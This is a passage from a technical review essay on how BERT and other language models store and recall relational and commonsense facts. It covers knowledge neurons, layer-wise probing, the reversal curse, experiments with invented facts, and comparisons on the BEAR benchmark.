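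2. Score each neuron by raising its activation from 0 to its normal value in 20 small steps, and adding up how strongly the probability of the right answer responds.
3. For each template, keep the neurons that score more than a fifth of the highest score.
4. Keep only the neurons that pass for most of the templates, so as to drop those that respond to a particular wording.

The score in the second step is called an integrated gradient. If $\bar{w}$ is the neuron's normal activation and $P(w)$ is the probability of the right answer when the activation is *w*, the score is

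$$\text{Attr} = \bar{w} \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha \bar{w})}{\partial w}\, d\alpha$$

The method found 4.13 neurons per fact on average, mostly in the top layers. The researchers adjusted the threshold in the fourth step until each relation averaged between two and five neurons, so the average reflects their choice of threshold and is not a finding about BERT.

The effects of changing the neurons are more informative. Setting a fact's neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activation raised it by 31%. When Dai and colleagues made the same changes to the most active neurons, the probability fell by 1.5% and 1.3% respectively. These are relative changes, so a drop of 29% would take a probability of 50% to about 35%, and the right answer might still be the most probable one.

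The first result also follows partly from how the neurons were chosen. By the formula above, a neuron's score is the drop in the right answer's probability when that neuron alone is set to zero, so the method selects neurons whose removal lowers that probability. The result still shows that a handful of neurons out of nearly 37,000 can have a sizeable effect.

Dai and colleagues also tested the neurons on sentences from the web. The average activation was 0.485 for sentences that contained both the subject and the object, with the object hidden, and 0.019 for sentences that contained only the subject, with random words hidden. Part of this gap may arise because the hidden word is a name in the first kind of sentence and often isn't in the second. Some of their examples avoid this problem. With "Dublin" hidden in both sentences, the neurons for Ireland's capital had an activation of 5.77 for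 "Dublin is the capital and largest city of Ireland" but only 1.27 for a sentence that called Dublin an iconic destination in Ireland.

Finally, they tried to replace facts by subtracting the old answer's vector from the values of these neurons and adding eight times the new answer's vector. The new answer became BERT's first choice in 34.4% of cases, compared with none when they edited random neurons.

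### Do shared neurons store the relation?

Pairs of facts with the same relation shared 1.23 neurons on average, compared with 0.09 for pairs with different relations. BERT therefore doesn't use a completely separate set of neurons for each fact, but the shared neurons need not represent the relation. For native languages, a neuron that makes BERT more likely to predict any language, or the common answer "French", would also count as shared. Paraphrases can't rule this out, because all paraphrases of a fact have the same answer.

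Dai and colleagues came closer to testing for a stored relation when they found the 20 neurons that recurred most often among a relation's facts and set their values to zero. They measured the effect by perplexity, roughly the inverse of the probability that the model assigns to the right answer.

| Erased relation | Rise in perplexity, same relation | Rise in perplexity, other relations |
|---|---|---|
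| Place of birth | 106.6% | 1.1% |
| Country of citizenship | 36.7% | 4.2% |
| Occupation | 128.2% | 4.3% |
| Work location | 141.2% | 10.1% |

Erasing the neurons for place of birth made the correct birthplaces about half as probable and barely affected other relations, some of which also have cities as answers. This is some evidence that the neurons do more than favour cities. But the last column is an average over all the other relations, so it could hide a large effect on one of them, such as place of death.

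Ushio, Camacho-Collados and Schockaert (2023), in *RelBERT*, asked whether a model represents relations explicitly or only stores a list of facts. They fine-tuned RoBERTa to give similar vectors to pairs of words with similar relations. The resulting model could recognise a relation, such as the one between a thing and its category, even when the fine-tuning data contained no examples of it. They concluded that common relations between words "must have some kind of explicit representation" in the original model, but that it remains unclear how the model encodes them. However, their model was given both words, so it only had to recognise a relation, not recall an object.

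### Reading answers from each layer

BERT normally produces its answer only after the last layer. *BERTnesia* trained a separate output step for each of BERT-base's 12 layers, using text from Wikipedia and leaving BERT itself unchanged. Every layer could then be tested on LAMA's questions.

Accuracy rose slowly through the lower layers and steeply after layer 8, which is consistent with Dai and colleagues' finding that most fact neurons are near the top. The pattern varied by relation. Scores roughly doubled at the last layer for about 15% of the T-REx relations, and official languages were recognisable only in the last two layers. About 7% of relations scored highest at an earlier layer, including "member of", whose score fell towards the end.

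Some right answers ranked first in the middle of the network but not in the last layer. For "Rocky Balboa was born in [MASK]", layer 10 ranked "Philadelphia" first, but the last layer ranked it 26th. The last layer missed 18% of the T-REx answers that at least one layer got right, and about a third of those from LAMA's other sources, including ConceptNet.

These figures probably overstate how much BERT knows but fails to output. With twelve layers, the right word will sometimes rank first at one of them by luck. On ConceptNet, the last layer might also replace the listed answer with another good one, such as "fishing" for "fish", which would be scored as forgetting. Even counting every answer that ranks first at an earlier layer would raise BERT-base's ConceptNet score only from about 15% to about 22%, so most of the missing answers don't rank first at any layer.

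### What further training erases

The same researchers tested versions of BERT that they had fine-tuned for other tasks. The next table shows how many T-REx relations scored higher at an earlier layer than at the last one, and each model's loss when it still had to restore hidden words, where lower is better. MS MARCO is a collection of web passages for training search systems.

| Further training | Relations best read before the last layer | Masked loss |
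|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2.12 |
| Ranking passages, MS MARCO | 2% | 2.06 |
| Restoring words, MS MARCO | 10% | 1.93 |
| Restoring words, SQuAD | 12% | 1.76 |
| Reading comprehension, SQuAD 2 | 17% | 2.78 |
| Recognising names | 26% | 3.76 |
| Reading comprehension, SQuAD 1 | 43% | 2.93 |

All fine-tuning caused some forgetting, mostly in the upper layers. Fine-tuning on reading comprehension erased 53%, and fine-tuning on ranking erased 35%. The researchers suggest that ranking depends on knowledge of which things are related, while reading comprehension only requires finding the answer in a passage. Part of the loss may come from the models becoming worse at filling in masked words. That can't explain all of it, because both models given further masked-word training became better at restoring words but generally worse at LAMA's questions. The one trained on MS MARCO lost many facts about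 people and places but kept its commonsense answers.

Researchers also trained BERT on LAMA's own sentences to find out how much it can hold. After ten passes, its ConceptNet score rose from 15% to 88%, and its T-REx score from 29% to 87%. BERT-base can therefore store most of LAMA's commonsense answers. But its masked loss rose by 156%, so learning these sentences made it worse at restoring masked words in ordinary text.

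### Facts or word patterns?

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, argue that the neurons found by Dai and colleagues hold patterns of word use, not facts. They applied the same method to grammar, looking for the neurons that make BERT choose "these" or "those" before a plural noun. The same neuron turned up for every such pair of words, and another for most singular pairs. Both were in the top layers, like the neurons for facts, and the method narrowed grammar down to a few neurons about as sharply as it did facts.

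When the researchers switched off the plural neuron, other plural words such as "several" also became less probable. So did "scattered", which usually precedes a plural noun but can precede a singular one ("scattered rioting"). The neuron's effect seems to reflect which words tend to occur together rather than the grammatical rule. Switching off such neurons rarely changed BERT's choice, and its accuracy on the grammar tests fell by at most 5.2 percentage points.

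Niu and colleagues also tested ROME, a method that rewrites a fact by changing feed-forward weights in a left-to-right model. After an edit changed Canada's capital to Rome, GPT-2 XL completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", but it still completed a sentence beginning with "Ottawa" by naming Ottawa as the capital of Canada. After another edit, its output recommended a lawyer for a toothache but still a dentist for "tooth pain". They argue that an edit to real knowledge would also change the output for reversed statements and synonyms.

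The grammar results are a strong objection to calling these neurons a store of facts, because the method can evidently find neurons for any regular pattern. But they don't show that the neurons play no part in recalling facts. Dai and colleagues also leave open whether a model can use the stored knowledge for anything beyond filling gaps. The failed edits are harder to interpret. Before the edit, GPT-2 XL's output recommended a dentist for both "toothache" and "tooth pain". The model may have learned two separate associations, or ROME may have changed only one route to a single stored fact.

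### Relations in newer models

Most recent work on this question uses left-to-right models. In *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked in Llama 2 for neurons that respond to a relation regardless of the subject. For each of 12 relations, they chose the 3,000 feed-forward neurons that best distinguished prompts about that relation from prompts about others, or about 0.4% of the feed-forward neurons in the smaller of their two models. They then switched these neurons off and tested the model on 50 facts with new subjects.

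Accuracy fell clearly for most relations, while switching off 3,000 random neurons made little difference. Because the subjects were new, this is better evidence for a shared representation of the relation than the overlap in BERT. The new questions used the same templates, so the neurons might have responded to the wording. But accuracy also fell in nearly all five other languages the researchers tried, so English wording can't fully explain the drop. The neurons could still partly represent the type of answer.

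Most of these neurons were in the middle layers. Some relations shared many of them, and the sets for a person's mother and father had 2,053 of 3,000 in common. Switching off a relation's neurons almost never reduced accuracy to zero, and the facts the model still recalled tended to be those that appear more often in a large collection of web text. Switching them off sometimes improved answers about another relation.

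Attention also carries information about the relation. In *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, Popovič and Färber (2026) studied attention heads, the units within a layer that each gather information from other positions. They trained a simple classifier to identify the relation in a sentence from what each head contributes just before the model generates the object. Given five relations and five examples of each, the classifier was right about 90% of the time in Llama 3 and Qwen3 models. Accuracy fell to about 65% when it could use only what the heads took from the subject. Because the prompt included the rest of the sentence, the experiment shows where the model processes the relation expressed in the text, but doesn't show where it stores the fact.

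Causal tracing has produced some evidence about masked models. The researcher adds noise to the subject so that the model gets the answer wrong, then restores one internal state at a time and measures how far the right answer recovers. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applied this method to four models, including masked diffusion models, which are trained much as BERT is. In all four, recovery was strongest at two sites: the feed-forward parts of the early to middle layers at the last word of the subject, and the attention parts of the upper layers at the answer position. Recovery at the first site was weaker in the masked models, which suggests that they spread recall over more of the network. *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* (2024) found a similar early site in mT5, which also learned by restoring hidden text, but the site extended over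 all the layers that read the input.

Dai and colleagues examined only the masked position, so their method could not have found a site at the subject's tokens. The neurons they found near the top of BERT may help to output a fact that other parameters supply.

### Have researchers located commonsense triples?

None of these studies identifies neurons in BERT for a commonsense triple such as (butter, made of, milk). Dai and colleagues looked only at encyclopedic facts, and *BERTnesia* analyzes ConceptNet by layer rather than by neuron.

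*Editing Common Sense in Transformers* (Gupta, Mondal and colleagues, 2023) applied causal tracing to GPT-2 as it classified statements such as "Soil absorbs oil" as plausible or implausible. Without fine-tuning, GPT-2 XL was right only 51% of the time, and tracing showed no clear location. After fine-tuning, it was right 77% of the time, and the feed-forward parts of the early layers mattered most. Fine-tuning may have created this pattern, so the result isn't good evidence about where the original model held commonsense knowledge, if it held any.

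*Commonsense Knowledge Editing Based on Free-Text in LLMs* (2024) traced knowledge about everyday events, such as what someone about to get married wants to do. It reports that this knowledge is spread across the feed-forward and attention parts of many layers, while facts are concentrated in fewer places. But its commonsense answers average 16 tokens, while its example of a fact, "Beats Music is owned by Apple", has a one-word answer. A model may need more of its layers to write a long phrase, whatever kind of knowledge it expresses.

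The same obstacle would affect a search for commonsense neurons in BERT. These methods measure how the probability of the right answer changes, and BERT gives many of ConceptNet's answers very little probability to begin with. If a search for "milk" found no clear location, BERT may store the fact diffusely or may never have learned it.

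## Is relational structure hard for a masked model to store?

BERT may predict that butter is made from "wood", even if its training text states plainly that butter is made from milk, because masked training stores relations poorly. The training loss rewards a model for predicting hidden words from the words around them. It doesn't require the model to link a subject to an object through a relation in a form that the model can reverse or combine with other facts.

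Kwon and colleagues (2022) proposed this explanation for commonsense triples. They conjecture that masked models mostly learn which words occur together "rather than precise meanings of relations". Their main support is that BERT gives similar answers for opposite relations, and that its success depends on how often the subject and object share a sentence. But a model that could store relations well would also do badly on facts that its training text rarely states. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2022) prefer this second explanation in *ASER*. They say that BERT and RoBERTa struggle with commonsense knowledge, especially about how events are connected, because any particular event is rare in text and people leave much of this knowledge unsaid.

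Masked training also treats (France, capital, Paris) and (butter, made of, milk) alike, so a fault in the method can't by itself explain why BERT does so much better on capitals. It could help explain the gap if commonsense triples depend more on the relation. Paris is probably the city most strongly associated with France, so that association is nearly enough to answer the question. Butter is associated with milk, bread, knives and the colour yellow, and only the relation determines which is right.

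### What the loss rewards

When a masked model reads a sentence that expresses the triple (*s*, *r*, *o*), it may have to restore any of the three parts. Training can therefore lower each of these losses:

$$-\log p(o \mid s, r) \qquad -\log p(s \mid r, o) \qquad -\log p(r \mid s, o)$$

The visible words usually include those that express the relation, and a model that ignored them would make worse predictions. For example, the masked word is likely "bread" in "Butter is spread on [MASK]" but "milk" in "Butter is made from [MASK]". The loss therefore rewards some sensitivity to relations. But a model could lower the three losses by learning three separate associations, without storing the fact as a single record. Combining two facts also wouldn't lower the loss unless the conclusion appears in the text.

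Tests on Google's released BERT can't easily distinguish these possibilities, because a correct answer may be either a sentence from its training text or an inference. Most of the useful evidence comes from models that researchers trained on invented facts.

### Invented biographies

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, generated short biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography has six sentences, which give the person's date of birth, city of birth, university, major, employer and city of work. A typical sentence is "She spent her early years in Princeton, NJ."

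They trained a BERT-like model on these biographies from scratch. It had the structure of the smallest GPT-2, changed so that each position could use the words on both sides, and it learned by restoring whole words, 15% of which were selected at random. They then trained it further on questions about half of the people and tested it on questions about the other half. Its training had included the biographies of this second half but no questions about them. After each question, the researchers put one [MASK] for every token of the answer, which revealed the answer's length. They counted an answer as right only if the model restored every token.

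The model did well on dates of birth and majors but poorly on the other four attributes. Rewording and reordering the biographies didn't solve the problem, and mixing the questions into the original training helped only slightly.

Allen-Zhu and Li attribute this to the words that masking leaves visible. If a person was born in "Bellevue, WA" and masking hides "Bellevue", a 15% masking rate leaves the state abbreviation "WA" visible more than 85% of the time. The model can lower its loss by linking "Bellevue" to "WA" instead of to the person. The test hides both words, so this link is useless there. A major is often a single word, such as "Music", and the month, day and year of a birth date don't predict one another, so the person's name is the best available clue to both.

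The explanation fits the pattern of results, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. A state only narrows down the city, so the name would still help the model choose among the cities in California. A direct test would hide "Bellevue" and "WA" together during training.

The format of the questions doesn't easily explain the failure. Allen-Zhu and Li also gave the model only a person's name and trained a simple classifier to read the person's attributes from the model's last layer. The classifier succeeded and failed on mostly the same attributes as the model did when answering questions.

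Left-to-right training can also leave facts in an unusable form. A left-to-right model that read one biography per person, always with the six facts in the same order, memorised the text almost perfectly but answered only 9.7% of the questions correctly. A classifier given the model's internal state could identify the employer only about 2% of the time until the model reached the word just before the employer's name. The model had apparently tied the employer to the preceding sentences rather than to the person. Training on five biographies per person, differently worded and ordered, raised the score to 96.6%. Varied text did not fix the problem in the masked model.

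This result doesn't apply directly to the butter example, because LAMA and the tests of Kwon and colleagues accept only one-token answers, which resemble the majors that the masked model recalled well. The same mechanism could still interfere in natural text, though the biographies don't test that. In "Butter is made by churning cream from cow's milk", the words "cream" and "cow's" already suggest "milk", so the model may learn little about butter from restoring "milk".

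### Answering a question in reverse

If a left-to-right model learns that Daphne Barrington, an invented person, directed a certain film, it often can't name her when given the film's title. Researchers call this the reversal curse. Masked training should be less prone to it, because it sometimes hides the name at the start of the sentence and has the model predict it from the film's title.

In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) trained BERT-large further on facts that could not have been in its original training data. The new data included some facts in both orders, so the model could learn that the relations work both ways, but it included the test facts in one order only. The model then correctly answered 86.4% of the reversed questions about invented celebrities and 60.2% of those comparing nonsense words, such as "femp are more dangerous than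 glon". A masked model trained from scratch on simple artificial facts reached 100%, while ordinary left-to-right models scored close to zero.

The success depended on which words the model had to restore during training. When the researchers never hid the source of a fact ("femp" in the example), the score on reversed questions fell to 0% on all three datasets. In another test, they hid the source and the relation but never the target, "glon", and the model failed to produce the target even in the original order.

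BERT's original training avoids this problem because it chooses which words to hide at random, so "butter" and "milk" are each hidden some of the time. Training on triples doesn't always avoid it. Kwon and colleagues, for example, hid only the object during fine-tuning. *Knowledge-Aware Procedural Text Understanding with Multi-Stage Training* (2020) describes a method that hides the subject, relation and object of each ConceptNet triple in turn. Hiding a whole long phrase removed too much information, so the method hides half of the phrase's tokens at a time. This leaves part of the answer visible, which Allen-Zhu and Li blame for the failure on "Bellevue, WA".

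Coda-Forno and colleagues also checked whether the models had learned only that two words belong together. If so, BERT should have completed "glon are more dangerous than [MASK]" with "femp", which reverses the comparison, but it never did. This is good evidence against the simplest version of the explanation, that a masked model stores pairs of words and ignores the relation. However, each comparison appeared in ten training examples, and BERT had already been trained on plenty of English text from which to learn how "more dangerous than" works.

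Coda-Forno and colleagues then tested whether a model stores a fact once or separately for each direction. They compared its internal state at the gap in a forward question, where the answer is the target, with its state at the gap in the reversed question, where the answer is the source. Across 20 facts, the two states were far apart. A simple classifier also had trouble telling whether a change in state was between a fact and its reverse or between two different facts about the same source. They conclude that the model holds two separate entries for each fact.

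This conclusion is plausible, but the distances are weak evidence for it. The two questions have different answers, so the states that produce those answers would differ even if both drew on the same record. The classifier could detect only linear patterns, as the researchers acknowledge. Their two analyses also give conflicting results on whether BERT groups facts by subject more strongly than the left-to-right model they trained with masked copies of the text.

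### One stored link, two word orders

Masked diffusion models, which are trained much like BERT, also handle reversal better than left-to-right models. Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, argue that masking alone doesn't explain this. Hiding A in "A is B" trains the model to predict A when B is to the right of the gap. In "B is [MASK]", B is to the left, an arrangement the model hasn't been trained on.

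Their answer comes from a model with a single attention layer. Its score for the answer A is

$$z_A = \sum_k \alpha_k \, Y_{A,\,x_k}$$

where $x_k$ is the word at position *k* and $\alpha_k$ is the attention that the gap pays to that position. $Y_{A,x}$ is a stored number for how strongly the word *x* supports the answer A. Word order affects the attention but not the stored number. When training on "[MASK] is B" raises $Y_{A,B}$, the query "B is [MASK]" benefits too. Suppose that training raises the number by 6, and that B receives attention of 0.5 in the trained order and 0.3 in the reverse. The contribution to A's score then rises by 3 in the trained order and by 1.8 in the reverse.

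Jeon and colleagues prove that a small training step that adjusts these stored numbers to lower the loss in one order also lowers it in the other. Under further assumptions, they show that the attention scores in the two orders tend to rise and fall together.

The proof requires the model to encode position by the distance between words. BERT instead adds a learned vector for each absolute position to the word's own vector, so a word's contribution depends on where it stands. The researchers tested the difference by training one-layer models on pairs of letters that always appeared in the same order. RoPE and ALiBi are two ways of encoding distance. The scores are percentages of right answers:

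| Encoding of position | Length of sequence | Trained order | Reverse order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute, as in BERT | 10 | 98.3 | 11.5 |
| Absolute, as in BERT | 20 | 97.8 | 27.8 |
| RoPE | 10 | 99.3 | 43.1 |
| RoPE | 20 | 97.4 | 55.7 |
| ALiBi | 10 | 99.7 | 99.8 |
| ALiBi | 20 | 99.5 | 99.5 |

A one-layer left-to-right model scored 0% in the reverse order. BERT-large did much better on the celebrities than the letter models did with absolute encoding, perhaps because it had seen other facts in both orders and they had not. The effect also appeared in LLaDA, a large masked diffusion model. Fine-tuning it on parent-child statements in one direction steadily raised the probability of the right answers in the other, though it stayed lower than in the trained direction.

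This theory and the finding of two entries per fact seem to conflict because the two groups mean different things by "reverse". Jeon and colleagues compare two word orders of a question whose answer is A, and both orders use $Y_{A,B}$. Coda-Forno and colleagues compare a question whose answer is B with one whose answer is A. In the one-layer model, those questions use $Y_{B,A}$ and $Y_{A,B}$, which are separate numbers, so the theory also has two entries for each pair of words. It also fits the result that reversal fails if the source is never hidden, since $Y_{A,B}$ then gets no training.

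Neither number represents the relation. In the one-layer model, "made" adds its own support for "wood" or "milk", but it can't change which answers "butter" supports. That would produce the kind of mistake BERT makes, where the template favours common materials and the subject adds a general association. BERT has 12 or 24 layers and can combine "butter" with "made of" before it reaches an answer, so the theory doesn't show that BERT works this way. Jeon and colleagues also leave open how a model learns which relations it may reverse.

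### Learning rules from triples

Kassner, Krojer and Schütze (2020) had already tested this in *Are Pretrained Language Models Symbolic Reasoners Over Knowledge?* They trained BERT from scratch on triples made of arbitrary strings, with a separate collection for each of six rules. Half of the relations in a collection followed the rule, and the rest linked strings at random. The training data included the premise in every case but the conclusion in only 90%, and the model had to supply the missing conclusions.

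| Rule | Example in English | Correct conclusions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetry | Barack married Michelle, so Michelle married Barack | 98.4 |
| Equivalence | A bird can fly, so a bird is able to fly | 98.3 |
| Inversion | John loves soccer, so soccer thrills John | 87.2 |
| Implication | A dog is a mammal, so a dog has hair | 80.5 |
| Negation | Jupiter is big, so Jupiter is not small | 20.5 |
| Composition | Leopards are faster than sheep and sheep are faster than snails, so leopards are faster than snails | 0.01 |

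The high score for symmetry is misleading. When Kassner and colleagues reversed facts from the random relations, BERT treated nearly all of them as symmetric too. They then added non-symmetric relations, in which the same entities appeared on both sides but never as a reversed pair. BERT recognised only 14.9% of the unseen test cases as non-symmetric. The inversion score was misleading in a similar way, and it fell to 17% when the data included evidence against reversing the facts.

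The BERT model that Kassner and colleagues trained only on artificial triples learned that order doesn't matter, as one would expect if it stored links between pairs of words. It had trouble learning that order matters for some relations and not others. This seems to conflict with the nonsense-word test, where BERT-large never wrongly reversed "more dangerous than". But BERT-large already knew English, in which most relations are not symmetric. Kassner and colleagues note that their finding might not hold with millions of examples of each relation.

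BERT's near-zero score for composition also improved with a richer version of the data, rising above 50% and peaking at 76%. In this version, things belonged to groups of ten, the data stated which things belonged together, and every member of a group had the same relations. For instance, planes might all be faster than cars, and cars faster than bikes. BERT may have learned about groups instead of chaining two facts, but everyday knowledge has this kind of structure too.

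The number of combinations made negation difficult. Reducing the number of attributes from 1,000 to 125 raised the score to 91%. But BERT still often gave the same answer with and without "not" for attributes that had no opposite, so it had learned pairs of opposites rather than the meaning of "not".

Kassner and colleagues also tested the released BERT-large and RoBERTa-large on reversible relations, and for each relation reported the result from the more consistent model. An answer is consistent if it fits the model's answer to the reversed question, whether or not it is true.

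| Relation | Consistent answers |
|---|---|
| Shares a border with | 152 of 154 |
| Capital of a country | 59 of 60 |
| Opposite of | 179 of 250 |
| Larger or smaller, countries | 54 of 153 |
| Larger or smaller, planets | 9 of 45 |

The models may have done well on borders and capitals by memorizing them, since Wikipedia states such facts in both directions. Comparisons of size are more revealing. The models had to choose between two words, such as "larger" and "smaller", in "Jupiter is [MASK] than Mercury" and again with the planets swapped. Random guessing would give consistent answers half the time. The models did worse because they often chose the same word in both orders, giving Brazil as smaller than Russia and Russia as smaller than Brazil.

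### Does "is a" carry over?

The transitivity of the "is a" relation matters especially for commonsense. If a siskin is a finch and a finch is a bird, then a siskin is a bird, and whatever is generally true of birds probably applies to it. Lin and Ng (2022), in *Does BERT Know that the IS-A Relation Is Transitive?*, tested whether BERT-base follows this rule. They used nouns from WordNet in which each is a kind of the next, such as "humanoid", "automaton" and "artifact".

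One study took BERT's internal vectors for two nouns in example sentences, joined them, and found the most similar pair in a labelled set, instead of asking BERT to fill a gap. If that pair was a thing and its category, the method classified the new pair as one too. It classified 72.6% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. When it correctly accepted both links in a chain (A is a B, B is a C), it accepted the conclusion (A is a C) 82.4% of the time, compared with 66.2% for conclusions overall.

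Lin and Ng take the missing 17.6% as a sign that BERT's predictions are not fully consistent. But some of those errors may come from the crude method of comparison, which judges every pair separately. The 82.4% may also overstate BERT's ability to make inferences, because the conclusion shares each of its nouns with one of the premises. If the vectors merely indicate that "humanoid" is a specific term and "artifact" a general one, the method will tend to get all three pairs right together, without inferring any of them from the others. The study shows that BERT's vectors carry information about categories, but it provides little evidence about whether BERT can combine two stored facts.

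### Fine-tuning on ConceptNet

If masked models lacked relational knowledge only because ordinary text seldom states it, training on relation triples should help, and the models should learn to distinguish opposite relations. Kwon and colleagues partially tested this by fine-tuning BERT on a third of their ConceptNet triples. Hits@100 on a different third rose from 37.3% to 70.9% for BERT-base and from 37.0% to 74.3% for BERT-large.

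The answers to opposite relations did not separate in the same way. These are BERT-large's figures in percent, with the results after fine-tuning averaged over the three test sets:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Words shared by the top tens for synonyms and antonyms | 41.1 | 50.4 |
| Listed antonyms ranked first for the synonym prompt | 12.9 | 4.3 |
| Listed antonyms in the top ten for the synonym prompt | 32.2 | 29.8 |
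| Listed synonyms ranked first for the antonym prompt | 5.0 | 8.5 |
| Listed synonyms in the top ten for the antonym prompt | 17.5 | 29.0 |

Kwon and colleagues emphasise that fine-tuning greatly reduced errors in the top-ranked prediction. This is true of the synonym prompt, but results for the antonym prompt got worse by every measure in the table. For BERT-base, the overlap between the two prompts' top ten predictions rose even more, from 44.2% to about 68%. BERT seems to have become better at finding words that ConceptNet connects to the subject, but not much better at distinguishing between the relations that connect them.

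Difficulty storing relations would explain this pattern, but the mix of training data could also explain it. The test has 20,065 samples for synonyms and only 3,457 for antonyms, so fine-tuning may have led BERT to predict synonyms whatever the prompt. The figures after fine-tuning also cover fewer subjects, because both relations had to fall in the same third of the data. Training on equal numbers of synonyms and antonyms for the same subjects would be a fairer test.

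### How much can the model hold?

Fine-tuning roughly doubled BERT's hits@100 without changing the model's size, so BERT is unlikely to be too small to produce commonsense answers. However, the test triples were not in the fine-tuning data, so the gain doesn't show how many new triples BERT could store.

Kassner and colleagues tested storage more directly by shrinking BERT to a single layer and giving it more facts than it could hold. Among 800,000 random facts, it recalled about 80% of those that appeared 100 times and almost none of those that appeared fewer than 15 times. Facts that fitted a pattern needed far less repetition. When most things in a group shared the same attributes, as most birds can fly, the model recalled all of the shared facts and about 80% of the exceptions after seeing each once. Repeating each exception ten times let the model learn all of them, but its recall of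 the shared facts then fell to about 90%.

A full-sized BERT can store far more, so these numbers don't apply to it. But the competition between patterns and exceptions suggests one way BERT could come to answer "wood" for butter. Many of the things people describe as made of something are made of wood, metal or glass, and the training text would have to repeat what butter is made of often enough for BERT to learn the exception. BERT-base learned most of LAMA's commonsense answers when trained on them directly, but its ordinary word prediction got worse. BERT may therefore be limited less by how many triples it can store than by how many it can store while still predicting words well.

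## Do left-to-right models recall relations better than masked ones?

Left-to-right models recall slightly fewer facts about people and places than masked models of the same size, though they should recall more if masked training stores relations poorly. The best left-to-right models score more than three times as high as BERT-large on such facts, but they are also at least 20 times its size. There is much less evidence on commonsense relations.

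### Why LAMA favours masked models

Some LAMA templates have words after the gap. In "[X] is affiliated with the [Y] religion", BERT can use the word "religion" to predict [Y], but a left-to-right model has to predict [Y] from only the words before it.

The one-token rule also makes models hard to compare, because they split words differently. Wiland and colleagues found that RoBERTa splits 88% of the country names they checked, while BERT splits 32%. A tester using RoBERTa-base would have to discard 63% of LAMA's items in the average relation, and every item about musical instruments. The shared vocabulary researchers use to compare models therefore shrinks with each model they add.

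Some answers occur more often than others in LAMA, which also helps any model that happens to favour the common ones. Many of LAMA's subjects rarely appear outside Wikipedia. BERT was trained on Wikipedia and GPT-2 was not, so BERT's higher score may reflect its training data rather than its training method.

### Scoring whole sentences

BEAR, the 2024 benchmark by Wiland and colleagues, turns each fact into a multiple-choice question. A program puts every candidate answer into the template, and the model's answer is the candidate whose sentence gets the highest score. For a left-to-right model, the score of a sentence *x* is its log-likelihood:

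$$\log P(x) = \sum_{t=1}^{|x|} \log P(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

A masked model doesn't define a probability for a whole sentence. BEAR instead hides each token in turn and adds up the results to get a pseudo-log-likelihood:

$$\text{PLL}(x) = \sum_{t=1}^{|x|} \log P(x_t \mid x_{\setminus t})$$

Here $x_{\setminus t}$ is the sentence without token *t* and without any later tokens of the same word. If the input included the "go" of "Togo" while BERT predicted the "To", the "To" would be easy to guess, and names with several tokens would score too high.

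Wiland and colleagues illustrate the ranking with the template "The capital of [X] is [Y]" and four candidate answers for Uganda. The last column shows the candidates' scores converted into shares that add up to 100%.

| Sentence | Score | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of Uganda is Kampala. | −6.2 | 65% |
| The capital of Uganda is Bandar Seri Begawan. | −7.1 | 26% |
| The capital of Uganda is Thimphu. | −8.4 | 7% |
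| The capital of Uganda is Buenos Aires. | −9.8 | 2% |

For a masked model, the sum also includes how well "Kampala" predicts "Uganda". When Wiland and colleagues counted only the answer's tokens, as LAMA does, accuracy fell significantly. LAMA's format may therefore miss some associations that masked models have stored.

BEAR has 7,731 facts from 60 relations. Most relations have about 23 candidate answers, each correct equally often. Wiland and colleagues chose well-known subjects, removed those whose names reveal the answer, and wrote three templates per relation.

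BEAR also drops Wikidata's relation between things and their materials, because the lists of materials are often incomplete. That relation would have been the closest to (butter, made of, milk). BEAR doesn't test commonsense knowledge, as its paper acknowledges.

### Scores by type and size

These are BEAR scores in percent, averaged over the three templates. Random guessing would score 4.7%.

| Parameters | Masked models | Left-to-right models |
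|---|---|---|
| 109–137 million | BERT-base 18.4, RoBERTa-base 16.4 | OPT 16.4, GPT-2 13.5 |
| 335–355 million | RoBERTa-large 21.5, BERT-large 19.9 | OPT 19.6, GPT-2 medium 19.0 |
| 0.8–1.6 billion | – | OPT 31.5, GPT-2 XL 26.2, GPT-2 large 22.2 |
| 2–2.7 billion | – | Gemma 51.5, OPT 37.3 |
| 6.7–7 billion | – | Mistral 65.4, Gemma 63.7, Llama 2 62.4, OPT 43.8 |
| 13–30 billion | – | Llama 2 (13 billion) 66.9, OPT (30 billion) 47.9, OPT (13 billion) 45.4 |

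At similar sizes, the masked models do slightly better. Wiland and colleagues suggest that using context on both sides may capture facts more effectively. But BERT's training on Wikipedia could also explain its lead over GPT-2, because BEAR's facts come from Wikidata and their subjects have Wikipedia pages.

The training text can matter more than the direction of prediction. XLM-RoBERTa-large, a masked model trained on many languages, has 561 million parameters but scored only 14.3%. Gemma, with 2 billion parameters, scored higher than the OPT model with 30 billion.

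Left-to-right models recall relations better as they get larger. OPT's score roughly tripled between its smallest and largest versions. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) reports a similar rise on LAMA for the SmolLM family, from 12.5% with 135 million parameters to 34.7% with 1.7 billion. The paper's models trained on anonymised text scored only 0.7% to 3.9%, so size doesn't help much if the training text lacks the names.

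It is less clear whether masked models would gain as much from being larger, because the largest one in the BEAR comparison has 561 million parameters. BERT-large beat BERT-base by only 1.5 points, but RoBERTa-large beat RoBERTa-base by 5.1. On everyday questions about numbers, the 11-billion-parameter T5, which learned by restoring hidden text, scored almost twice as high as BERT-large. BERT's small size is therefore a plausible cause of some of its errors.

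*Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?* (2025) reports a cleaner comparison, in which both kinds of model were trained at the same size. At 210 million parameters, masked models averaged about 85% on three sentence-classification tasks, compared with 82.8% for the left-to-right model. But these tasks don't measure how many relations a model has stored.

Wording also affected the models differently. BERT-base's accuracy on capitals fell by about 80% when the template used the phrase "has its governmental seat in", while Llama 2's didn't fall. Wiland and colleagues suspect that BERT was trained on too few styles of writing, but Llama 2's far larger size could also explain the difference.

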